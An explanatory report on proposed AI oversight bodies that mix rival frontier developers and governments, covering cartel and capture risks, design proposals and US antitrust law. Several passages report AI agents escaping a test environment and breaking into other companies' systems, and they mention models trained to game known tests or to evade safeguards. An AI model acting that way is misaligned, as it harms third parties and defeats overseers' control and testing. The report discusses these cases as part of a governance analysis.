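# Oversight bodies that seat rival AI developers and governments

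## What a shared oversight body is and how it can fail

A shared oversight body for artificial intelligence (AI) is an organization that includes both competing AI developers and at least one government in its decisions. Such a body would set safety rules for the most powerful AI models, and it might also test models, punish violations or order a delay. Stock trading and the electricity grid have had comparable organizations for years. The United States, where most of the proposals for AI originate, does not yet have one that can bind AI companies. Critics worry mainly that the companies may start to collude, and that the body may end up serving them, or a politician, instead of the public.

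The companies concerned are the frontier developers, which build the most capable AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) are the best-known American ones. There is no settled definition of a frontier developer. The legal researcher Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, would count any company with a model whose training took at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, a threshold that only a handful of models on the market meet. Thomas expects the threshold to need correcting and eventually replacing, because the amount of computation used in training is at best a rough guide to what a model can do.

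### Why rivals and governments want each other

*AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) describes how a developer that spends longer on safety testing releases its model later, loses customers to faster rivals, and may then lose the investors who pay for the computing power behind its next model. Every developer might prefer that all of them test thoroughly, but each has a reason to cut its own testing because it cannot count on the others to keep theirs. Social scientists call this a collective action problem, and writers on AI usually call it a race to the bottom.

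Thomas offers two cases. Anthropic dropped a guarantee about the safety of its new releases, saying that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were "blazing ahead". OpenAI shortened its safety testing before release. The Anthropic case is the better evidence because the company named competition as its reason.

A third case is weaker than it looks. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with threats to human survival, published an open letter calling on all developers to stop large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no developer paused. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, attributes this to competition, since no company could be confident that the others would follow. But Anthropic's chief executive saw little sense in a pause at the time for a different reason. Amodei (2026),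 in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones, so the extra months would have helped little.

The pressure is also not total. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "race to the top", in which one company's good practice attracts recruits and its rivals then copy the practice to win them back. Amodei has an obvious interest in this account, and he concedes that the race to the bottom is real. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Anthropic recently delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks. So a leading developer can exercise some caution by itself, though six weeks is much less than the extra year or two that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the danger.

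If the developers cannot fix this alone, a government could write the rules for them, but officials know much less than the companies do. The details that matter for judging a model's risk include its training data, training methods and internal test results. Thomas points out that much of this is either a trade secret or knowledge that people pick up on the job and never write down. It is hard for a state to hire those people. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer earns roughly $1 million a year, which is more than Congress allows civil servants to earn. Rules also become outdated, because each generation of models differs from the one that lawmakers had in mind.

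The developers lack authority over each other. A promise to test for longer benefits a company more if someone can check that its rivals are keeping the same promise, and can punish them if they are not. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), experts described the attraction of government backing as neutral verification, with the same rules for every company at the same time. Antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, adds a legal motive. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues that fear of this law may deter companies even from joint safety testing that would plainly do good.

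Developers have already faced government intervention without settled rules. In the early summer of 2026, the US government used export controls to force Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks, then pressed OpenAI into delaying the full release of one of its models. Officials and the companies ended both episodes through informal negotiation.

### What counts as a shared body

A shared oversight body needs both developers and governments to take part in its decisions, and many existing arrangements don't meet that definition. The Frontier Model Forum is an association in which most of the big American developers coordinate how they handle risk, but no government takes part in its decisions. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office in the US Commerce Department, evaluates models, but it belongs to the government alone.

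The form that has drawn the most attention is the self-regulatory organization (SRO), a private, industry-funded body that writes and enforces rules for its members under a government supervisor. The name is a little misleading, because the supervisor can approve, change or veto what the SRO does. The standard American example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which every US brokerage firm must join. FINRA writes a rule and sends it to the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, for approval. Once the rule is in force, FINRA inspects its members and can fine, suspend or permanently bar those that break it. A member that objects can appeal within FINRA, then to the Commission, then to a federal court. Several 2026 proposals would copy this arrangement for AI.

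FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms. Thomas expects an AI version to have perhaps a dozen, each with far more political weight than a stockbroker. A supervisor can watch a dozen companies closely, but so small a group can also reach a private understanding much more easily than 3,000 firms can.

### Cartel and capture

A cartel is a group of competitors who agree to limit competition among themselves for their own gain. Price fixing is the familiar method. The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research institute at George Mason University, says competitors who work together can also restrict output, shut out other firms and suppress innovation.

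Suppose four AI developers belong to an oversight body whose rules require 90 days of testing before any release, although the tests take 30 days. Each member learns from the testing calendar when its rivals will be ready, and over a few meetings the four reach an understanding that they will take turns launching, one per quarter. Each new model then faces no new competitor for three months. The developers don't have to hurry or cut prices, so customers wait longer and pay more. The harm comes from this agreement, and the 90-day rule may still be a sensible safety measure.

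Capture happens when a rule-maker is steered toward the interests of those it regulates, or of one political master, and away from the public's. Suppose the same four developers have no understanding about launches and compete as hard as ever. Engineers on loan from the four companies draft a rule that every new model must pass tests that cost $200 million to run. That is one percent of yearly revenue for a developer with $20 billion, but half for a start-up with $400 million, and the start-up gives up on building its model. Nobody conspired to produce this result. The engineers may have sincerely written down how their own employers test, and the supervisor, who had no better source of advice, approved the rule.

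An antitrust lawyer would find an agreement in the first story, but there may be none in the second, which is part of what makes capture hard to police. Capture can also happen without a shared body, for example in an ordinary government agency that depends on the industry for its information.

People already disagree about a version of the second story. David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's proposals "regulatory capture", arguing that big developers can absorb the fixed costs of compliance and the makers of small custom models cannot. Thomas thinks the danger is modest at the frontier, where a model already costs billions of dollars in computing power and compliance adds little. These claims are compatible, because Sacks is mostly worried about small models, and a high enough threshold would exempt many of them. But VandeHei and Allen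 note that safety advocates also worry about small models, because users can download some of them and customize them to remove the safeguards. That is a reason to lower the threshold, but lowering it strengthens Sacks's objection, so it matters a lot who sets it. Thomas expects established companies to want a threshold that favors them, and would leave the decision to the supervisor. Amodei replied to the charge of regulatory capture that it depends on what the regulation consists of, and that Anthropic tries to propose rules that put frontier companies at a disadvantage (Fortune, 2026).

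The two failures can reinforce each other. A cartel that keeps prices high normally attracts newcomers, who undercut it. If the $200 million test were also in place during the 90-day rotation, no newcomer could afford to enter, and the rotation could last for years.

A remedy for one failure can aggravate the other. A government official's presence makes it riskier for the four developers to discuss launch dates. But an official who can block a bad rule may also be able to delay a company that has displeased the president, or approve one too readily because it has pleased the president. Thomas takes this risk seriously for the United States, where the president can remove the heads of independent agencies at will after the ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Thomas does not accuse anyone of favoritism in the 2026 restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI, but they were based on so few published rules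 that an outsider would have had trouble telling favoritism from caution.

The conflict also runs the other way when the body uses openness to protect against capture. If it publishes its testing calendar, a start-up can see whether the body is making it wait longer than the big members, but the big members can also see each other's launch dates.

To address both dangers, Thomas proposes giving most board seats to independent governors, who have no material business tie to a regulated developer, and barring the president from removing them. This looks like the most promising idea available, but it shifts the problem to who picks the governors.

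### How the question became urgent in 2026

Until 2026, the idea of slowing AI down came mostly from academics and critics of the industry. Alarming disclosures changed that. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* traces these disclosures from April, when Anthropic revealed that an unreleased model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades, to July 21, when OpenAI said its AI agents had escaped a closed test environment and broken into the systems of at least two other companies.

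A week later, on July 28, employees of the leading developers published a short statement titled "Pacing the Frontier", which the blogger thezvi reprints in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signers warned that AI systems might soon automate AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They wrote that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" down. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing development across the whole frontier, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

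The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* gives the number of people who had signed the statement at launch, and the count rose over the following days. A tally from the first evening put the signers at about 4% of the combined staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, with half of them at Anthropic. That is a small share, but the signers included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement, while Musk's company was notably absent.

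On the morning of September 12, Amodei published the first of the two essays, which proposed a plan in three steps: outside evaluators with employee-like access inside each developer, then common standards and limits on the pace of progress among developers in democratic countries, then coordination with authoritarian states. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, describes the responses over the next nine hours. Musk changed his position and wrote that "Dario is right". Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the frontier needed pacing, and in the evening Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details needed work. The four had agreed on very little beyond the direction, but six days later subscribers to their chatbots filed an antitrust suit alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Lawsuit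 says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*.

The government's response so far has been voluntary. On September 29, President Trump signed an accord at the White House with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to read the auditor's reports. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and spoke of a committee of about ten people to oversee the whole effort. If that committee included both developers and officials and had something to decide, it could become a loose kind of shared body. By early December, calls for limits had grown louder, and Congress had passed no new law.

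### The decisions a founder faces

The founder of a firmer body has to make a series of choices, and the early ones constrain the later ones. The first is what powers the body will have, because these largely determine its members' antitrust risk and so what legal protection they need before they can cooperate. A body that only publishes test methods threatens competition far less than one that can hold back a release. The founder then has to allot seats and votes and decide what information rivals on the body may share with each other. If the body is to coordinate a slowdown, someone must be able to check that each developer has slowed. The body also needs supervision, and funding that doesn't give the funder control over it. Other governments will want a say in rules that affect them and may have little reason to trust an institution that answers to Washington.

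## Which powers to give the body

A founder can give an oversight body up to five powers. From narrowest to broadest, they are exchanging information about threats, writing standards, testing models, blocking releases, and coordinating a slowdown. The broader powers could prevent more harm, but they would also be more useful to a cartel or to a politician who favors certain developers.

### From sharing warnings to slowing everyone down

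Suppose a developer discovers that a criminal gang has tricked its model into writing ransomware. If it warns its rivals the same day, they can check their own systems for the same trick, and the gang can't simply switch to another chatbot. Such warnings carry little risk of a cartel, because they describe an attacker and don't need to mention prices or launch plans. The risk grows if a warning concerns an unreleased model, because the model's abilities give rivals some idea of when it will go on sale. Sharing warnings could also lead to a mild form of capture, since officials who learn about threats mostly from the big developers will probably hear more about the dangers of other models than about those of the developers' own. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) asks for legal certainty when developers share threat intelligence, testing methods and lessons from incidents.

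Common standards would let outsiders compare developers. At present each company defines its own risk levels, so a model that counts as high-risk at one might not at another. The main danger is capture. For example, a security standard might require developers to keep their models on a kind of hardware that only three of them own. This would protect the models from theft but also shield those three companies from competition. Even a voluntary standard can have this effect if banks and hospitals refuse to buy models that don't meet it, or if courts treat it as the measure of reasonable care.

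The power to test models would let the body check developers' claims independently. Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, suggests tests for dangerous skills in cybersecurity and biology, and for signs that a model deceives people or tries to get around its safeguards. Developers would help design the tests at first. But a company that knows the tests in advance can train its model to pass them, so Hassabis wants the body to learn to write its own and keep them secret from developers. Writing its own tests would also make the body less dependent on the industry.

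A testing requirement can hold up a model even if nobody has the power to block it. Suppose a law requires a test before every release, and the testing office has one team and five models waiting. The fifth developer may lose months of sales although nobody has found anything wrong with its model, and whoever decides the order of the queue has power over all five. OpenAI would put a deadline in the law and let the developer release the model if the testers miss it. This protects developers from delay, but it also lets Congress quietly disable the tests by giving the office too little money to finish them on time.

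The power to block a release gives the tests consequences, but it is easy to abuse. If four developers vote on a rival's model, each may gain customers by voting no. If a government official decides instead, every developer has a strong reason to please that official. Wrongly approving a model also does damage, because customers may trust it more once the body has let it through.

The power to block releases also leaves a gap. OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' systems from a test environment, so a rule about releases wouldn't have stopped them. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports on a House bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. Depending on its final wording, such a law could cover more than a check before release.

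A coordinated slowdown would give researchers time to study existing models, and no developer would lose its place by being careful. But it also resembles what antitrust law exists to prevent, because competitors would be agreeing to offer less and to release it later. The leading companies would stay ahead for as long as the slowdown lasted, and they might not be eager to end it. Much depends on who decides, since developers who vote for a slowdown are making an agreement with one another, which they wouldn't be doing if each simply obeyed a legal limit on the pace of development. A separate bill from Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks addresses the antitrust side of cooperation on safety.

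### What developers and the US government already do together

The US government already has weak or informal versions of most of these powers. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests some models before release under voluntary partnerships with their developers. A June 2026 executive order, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", added a voluntary review. According to Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026), developers notify the government of models that advance the state of the art in areas sensitive for national security, and give it early access to them. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* welcomed the order as an incremental step and asked for much more.

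The restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI that summer showed that the government can also block a model without a law made for the purpose. If a founder leaves the blocking power out of the body's charter, the government still has that power and may go on using it case by case.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a pledge that six companies signed in September, covers different subjects. ("Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI.) *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models' abilities and behavior during training and use, including whether they break into systems they aren't authorized to access. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, an outside auditor should check it again, and a board committee should make sure that any problems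 are fixed.

The accord has no legal force, though its text says that laws or regulations may eventually make sense. The signatories disagree about how much they have done. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

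The companies also promised to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, a clause that deserves more attention than it has received. It gives them the second power on the founder's list, and no agency can legally veto what they agree on. Under those conditions, regular meetings of rivals have some of the cartel risk of a shared body and few of its safeguards.

The White House doesn't seem to want a firmer arrangement. Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). Five days later, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Clayton once chaired the Securities and Exchange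 Commission, so he knows how a government agency supervises an industry body. But the force isn't a body shared by developers and governments, because its named members, Clayton, Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, are all officials.

### The European code of practice

The European Union holds a similar dialogue with developers, but backs it with a law. Its AI Act places duties on companies that build general-purpose models, and a code of practice from July 2025 describes one way to fulfill them. Independent experts drafted the code after consulting developers, researchers and civil society groups. Several American developers have signed it, but Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

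Companies that sign the safety chapter send their safety framework to the European Commission's AI Office, which oversees these models. They also send a report on each model that could pose a "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in most American proposals.

The AI Office also chairs a taskforce where rival signatories discuss how to apply the code, but these companies have no vote on enforcement. Only the Commission can fine a developer, by up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, or make it restrict or withdraw a model under these rules. A company that leaves the code still has to obey the Act, whereas one that leaves the White House Accord is under no federal law that sets safety rules for frontier models.

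### Designs that copy FINRA

In June 2026, Google published its plan for a frontier AI regulatory organization (FARO), an SRO whose board would include independent directors and industry representatives. A department such as Commerce, Treasury or Energy could supervise it. Google argues that a private body could pay market salaries, and that its employees could get security clearances to see classified information about threats.

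A company would become a member once it had developed a frontier model. Like Thomas, Google would start with a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations. Either the FARO or the National Institute of Standards and Technology (a federal agency) would then replace that threshold with a test of capabilities, such as whether a model can give expert-level help in making a biological weapon. The agency would be the safer choice, since the FARO's board would include companies with a stake in how the test is set.

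The FARO would begin by checking procedures. Each developer would publish its own safety framework and hire an auditor once a year to assess whether it had followed that framework. Before releasing a materially new model, the developer would attest to the FARO that it had followed the framework and tested the model properly. Audits of the models themselves would come later, after the FARO had adopted technical standards. Until then, a developer with a weak framework could pass every audit by following it.

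Google also proposes three protections for the companies under audit. Auditors would see a predefined set of documents, such as the model cards that summarize a model's abilities and test results. A company could respond to the findings and plan its corrections before the auditor finished the report. The final report would go to the FARO in confidence. Secrecy is reasonable because a report might reveal trade secrets or weaknesses that hackers could exploit, but it would also keep the public from knowing whether the FARO had acted on an unfavorable audit. Google leaves open whether the industry representatives on the board could read their rivals' reports, although they would be the people most able to misuse the information.

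Hassabis runs Google DeepMind, but he proposes a considerably stronger standards body than its parent company wants. His would also resemble FINRA and get most of its money from industry. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI. The body would define frontier models by their scores on a set of benchmarks rather than by a computing threshold. Developers would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, every frontier model, including foreign and downloadable ones, would have to pass them before deployment in the United States.

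Hassabis's plan includes both of the strongest powers. A model that failed a test could not enter the American market, and the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers "if deemed necessary". Hassabis doesn't say who would decide this. For antitrust purposes, it matters a great deal whether the decision would belong to the government or to a board that includes the developers.

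Press reports attribute a third version to Bessent, in which the SEC would supervise the industry body. The SEC has overseen FINRA for decades but has no particular expertise in AI, so it could more easily judge whether the body had followed fair procedures than whether a test for biological weapons was any good.

### Designs with a government regulator

In June Amodei proposed to regulate AI roughly as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. A qualified third party would test every model above a computing threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The tester could be a government agency or a private organization that the government authorizes and inspects. If the results showed an unacceptable risk, the government could block the model or reverse its release.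 Amodei would limit this power to the four dangers and add protections against political favoritism.

By November, Amodei wanted to go further, and in his second essay on pacing the frontier he outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators inside the developers, limits on the speed at which AI improves itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. The government could block risky training as well as releases, and a developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Such a rule would partly close the gap that release checks leave, because it would also apply to models that are never released. Amodei still considers a general pause neither possible nor desirable.

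OpenAI's plan would strengthen CAISI. Congress would make the office permanent and fund it, its director would report to a cabinet member, and it could recruit quickly at competitive pay. Once it had enough staff and computing power, developers would have to let it evaluate the most capable models before release. CAISI would recommend safeguards but could not approve or block a release. The developer would make that decision, publish the findings and explain how it had responded. Outside organizations certified by CAISI would also regularly assess companies above a certain capability level, partly to measure how far AI had begun to accelerate its own development.

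Public findings would put some pressure on a developer, since customers and courts could see that it had ignored a warning. It is uncertain how well this would work, because a company that believes its rivals are about to overtake it might accept the embarrassment. OpenAI also wants the federal framework to override state laws on the same risks, which would stop states from filling the gap with tougher rules.

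Three proposals in Congress would give a regulator stronger powers than OpenAI suggests. The AI policy publication Transformer compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, without overriding stronger state laws. Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model, while Representative Lori Trahan's revised version of the FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, a long delay given how fast AI changes.

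| Design | Who writes the rules | Who tests | Who can block a release | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FARO (Google) | The FARO, subject to an agency's veto | Developers at first, with yearly outside audits of their procedures; later independent auditors | Not spelled out; the FARO would verify safety practices before launch | Industry |
| Standards body (Hassabis) | The body, under federal oversight | The body, with federal agencies and the national laboratories | Nobody at first; later a model must pass to enter the US market | Mostly industry |
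| Aviation-style regulator (Amodei) | The government | A government agency or authorized private testers | The government, for four kinds of risk | Left open |
| Stronger CAISI (OpenAI) | Congress, with standards from CAISI | CAISI and the assessors it certifies | Nobody | Congress |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Congress, without binding federal safety standards | Evaluations under a Commerce Department regulator | The government | Congress, unless the law adds fees |
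| MONITOR Act | Congress and a Commerce Department regulator | Evaluations under the regulator | The government, whose approval a developer needs in advance | Congress, unless the law adds fees |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | Congress and a Commerce Department regulator | Includes government evaluators inside the companies | The government, which could also limit the growth of capabilities | Congress, unless the law adds fees |

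### Where the plans stood in December 2026

Nobody had put any of these designs into practice by early December. The FARO and the standards body existed only as proposals. CAISI's work with developers was still voluntary, without the mandatory evaluations that OpenAI wants. The companies had begun to carry out parts of Amodei's program themselves, mainly by admitting embedded evaluators.

The FRONTIER Act had the longest history in Congress. In June, Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, released a draft that would have suspended state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, with Trahan as a cosponsor. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill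 to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes uniform national standards that would prevent a patchwork of state rules and give larger developers more duties, such as independent audits and incident reports. Over six months, Trahan moved a long way toward stricter regulation, and her later revision of the bill would let states keep stronger laws and let the government block dangerous models.

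Progress through Congress was much slower. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of the eleven had reached the House floor by mid-September. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing their leaders for a vote on their own AI bill. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill it hasn't passed by then.

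The three leading proposals in Congress all put the regulator inside a government department. The SRO has prominent supporters in the industry, but in December the lawmakers most interested in strict rules were leaning against it.

### Private body or government agency

The case for an SRO is strongest on staffing and speed. A private body with industry money could hire engineers the civil service can't afford. It could also revise its tests every quarter, as Hassabis suggests, while a federal agency often needs a year or more to take a new rule through public comment and defend it in court. Developers' representatives would know which tests are practical, and companies might resist the rules less if they had helped write them.

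Most of these advantages come from private status and industry funding, and a body can have both without giving developers any seats. Google's own list of precedents includes one such body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. Congress created it in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, to inspect the firms that audit public companies. It is a private corporation funded mostly by fees from those companies, but the SEC appoints its five members, who work full-time and may not share in the profits of an audit firm. A similar body for AI could pay engineers well without seating rival developers on its board. It would lack the developers' inside knowledge, though an advisory panel could supply much of that.

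Google's list also includes the American Medical Association, which is a poor precedent for a body that has to control companies that would rather not obey. American doctors don't have to join the association, and they get their licenses from state boards.

The case for a government regulator rests mainly on the power to block a company from selling its product. That is a serious step, and voters can hold an elected government responsible for it more easily than a private board. OpenAI writes that no single lab, company or interest group should decide the pace of AI development. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, argues that Congress left social media companies to regulate themselves and that this failed. A government regulator can also decide without bringing competitors together, which removes one obvious opportunity for them to form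 a cartel.

A regulator that gives developers no seats may still depend on them. The FAA, Amodei's model for an AI regulator, has long authorized employees of aircraft makers to do part of its certification work because it lacks the staff. Boeing employees did much of this work on the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and investigators found that the FAA hadn't fully understood the flight-control system involved. Aircraft makers had no seats at the FAA, but the agency relied on Boeing's engineers to tell it how the plane worked. An AI regulator could easily end up in the same position. OpenAI's suggestion that AI researchers serve temporary terms in government would give the regulator more expertise, but some of these researchers would be judging companies they hoped to work for afterward.

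A founder can divide the five powers among several institutions. Industry seats are easiest to justify on a body that handles threat information or standards, because developers know the most about current threats and workable standards, and mistakes in those areas usually do limited damage. Testers need to understand the models but not answer to the companies that made them. Amodei's private testers could do this job if the government assigned them to developers. If each developer chose and paid its own tester, the lenient ones would get the most work.

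Blocking releases and ordering a slowdown are better left to the government, because rivals gain too much from using those powers against each other or for their common benefit. This raises the risk of political favoritism, which Amodei's safeguards would have to limit. Officials should at least have to publish their reasons for blocking a model, and the developer should be able to appeal quickly to a court.

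## What antitrust law forbids rivals to agree on

An agreement between developers to hold back a model would be subject to Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which since 1890 has banned every "contract, combination ... or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Taken literally, these words would outlaw most business contracts, because any contract restrains the people who sign it. Courts therefore apply the ban only to unreasonable restraints. A judge has to ask whether the companies made an agreement, and then whether the agreement was unreasonable.

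### What counts as an agreement

A developer that delays its own model by two months because the tests went badly has made no agreement with anyone. If its rivals read about the delay and decide to take more time themselves, that is usually lawful too. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that companies don't break Section 1 merely by behaving alike, even if each watches the others closely.

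Antitrust law treats rivals differently once they commit themselves to one another, which they can do without signing anything. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the manager of a cinema chain sent eight film distributors a letter that named all eight as recipients. The manager asked each to impose the same conditions on competing cinemas, such as a minimum ticket price. Nobody proved that the distributors had discussed the plan with each other, but the Supreme Court found a conspiracy because each distributor knew that the plan called for joint action and went along with it.

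A chief executive who publicly invites rivals to slow down takes some legal risk, at least if the rivals then do it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can also act against an invitation that nobody accepts, under its separate power over unfair methods of competition. In 2006 it charged Valassis, a publisher of newspaper advertising inserts, after its chief executive described on a public call with investors how a price war with the company's only rival might end. The FTC didn't allege that the rival had agreed, and Valassis settled.

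### The per se rule and the rule of reason

Under the per se rule, some agreements are illegal whatever their purpose or effect, including agreements between competitors to fix prices, rig bids, divide up customers or limit output. Such agreements almost never benefit buyers, so courts don't examine the effects of each one. A company on trial for price-fixing can't argue in its defense that its prices were fair.

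A limit on output can escape the per se rule if it is a reasonably necessary part of a useful joint project. For example, two developers who build a test for dangerous skills in biology might agree to keep the questions secret. That agreement is a restriction, but the test would be worthless without it. Courts also hesitate to apply the per se rule to a type of arrangement they haven't seen before, or in an industry where rivals have to cooperate to have a product at all. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court struck down limits on televised college football, but it didn't apply the per se rule because teams can't play without common rules.

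Courts judge most other agreements by the rule of reason, which weighs how much an agreement harms competition against how much it helps competition. This normally takes three steps. Suppose several developers agree that each will run the same cybersecurity test before releasing a model, and a customer sues. The customer must first show that the agreement substantially harmed competition, for example by delaying new models or raising prices. If so, the developers must show a benefit to competition, perhaps that businesses can now compare models. The customer can still win by showing that the developers could have achieved the same benefit with less harm, for instance by publishing the test and leaving each company free to use it.

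Whether a court applies the per se rule or the rule of reason often decides the case. The law professor Michael Carrier examined 222 rule-of-reason cases in 2009 and found that courts had thrown out 97% of them because the plaintiff couldn't show harm to competition. Under the per se rule, the plaintiff doesn't have to show such harm.

### Who can sue

The Justice Department and the FTC can both bring civil cases. Only the Justice Department can bring criminal charges, usually for clear per se offenses, and an executive can face up to ten years in prison. State attorneys general can sue on behalf of their residents, so a federal official's promise to leave AI developers alone doesn't bind Texas or California.

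Private plaintiffs bring most antitrust cases, according to an FTC statement that Felstead quotes. They can claim treble damages, or three times what the violation cost them, plus their legal fees. Suppose 20 million people pay for chatbots, and a jury finds that an illegal delay made each subscription worth $2 a month less for a year. The subscribers lost $480 million, so the damages are $1.44 billion. Each company in the agreement is liable for the full amount, and one that pays more than its share can't recover the difference from the others. A company's lawyers may therefore advise against a joint safety project that would probably survive in court.

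### Why safety is no defense

In the 1970s, engineers warned of a race to the bottom in their profession, much as AI developers now do in theirs. The code of ethics of the National Society of Professional Engineers forbade members to discuss fees until a client had chosen an engineer, which ruled out competitive bidding. When the Justice Department sued, the Society argued that engineers who had to bid low would take less care over their designs, and that buildings and bridges might become unsafe.

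The Supreme Court rejected this defense in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). It held that a defendant can justify a restraint only by its effect on competition. It didn't find that the engineers were insincere or that cheap engineering was harmless. Someone who believes that competition itself does harm has to take that argument to Congress. Felstead quotes the Court's description of the Society's defense as "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman ...". The Court added that cars, drugs, food and aircraft parts can also hurt people if they are badly made, so an exception for dangerous products would amount to repealing the statute.

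Eight years later, the Court applied the same reasoning to a group of dentists in Indiana who had refused to send X-rays to insurance companies. The dentists argued that insurers who relied on X-rays alone would make bad decisions about treatment. The Court didn't accept that patients and insurers needed protection from information they had asked for.

*Professional Engineers* does leave room for safety measures that don't harm competition, or that improve it. A shared test for AI models is a good example. A hospital can't easily tell which of two models is harder to trick into revealing patient records. If both developers publish results from the same test, the hospital can choose the safer model, and the developers have a new reason to compete on safety. There is also a good argument for joint research when each company would otherwise wait for a rival to pay for work that everyone can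 copy.

A pause is much harder to describe this way. Developers might say that a catastrophe would destroy demand for AI or lead governments to shut the industry down, so a pause now would mean more and better products later. But a court would have to predict a catastrophe to accept this, and oil producers could make a similar claim about saving their industry from ruinous competition. This is essentially the engineers' argument again. The developers would also have to explain why each of them couldn't simply delay its own models or ask Congress for a law. They could answer that a company that delays alone just falls behind its rivals, but this too is a complaint about competition.

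Felstead sees some hope that judges might be more lenient toward a pause triggered by independent tests, because AI could cause catastrophic harm to people who never bought or sold it. This is possible, but unsafe bridges can also harm people who didn't hire the engineer, and the Supreme Court still rejected a safety defense of engineers' ban on competitive bidding in National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States (1978).

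### Two cartels against cleaner cars

Competition can also produce safety, and companies have sometimes conspired to prevent it from doing so. In January 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association, alleging that they had agreed since 1953 not to compete to develop and install pollution-control equipment. According to the complaint, the companies could have fitted a device that recycles engine fumes to cars across the country for the 1962 model year, and at least some were willing to, but they agreed to wait until 1963 outside California.

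As part of the arrangement, the companies shared their pollution-control patents with one another free of charge. The Justice Department regarded this sharing as part of the conspiracy, although it looked public-spirited. A company that has to give every invention to its rivals gains little by inventing first. The same concern could apply to AI developers who want to pool all their safety research, although sharing a finding is very different from promising that no company will get ahead.

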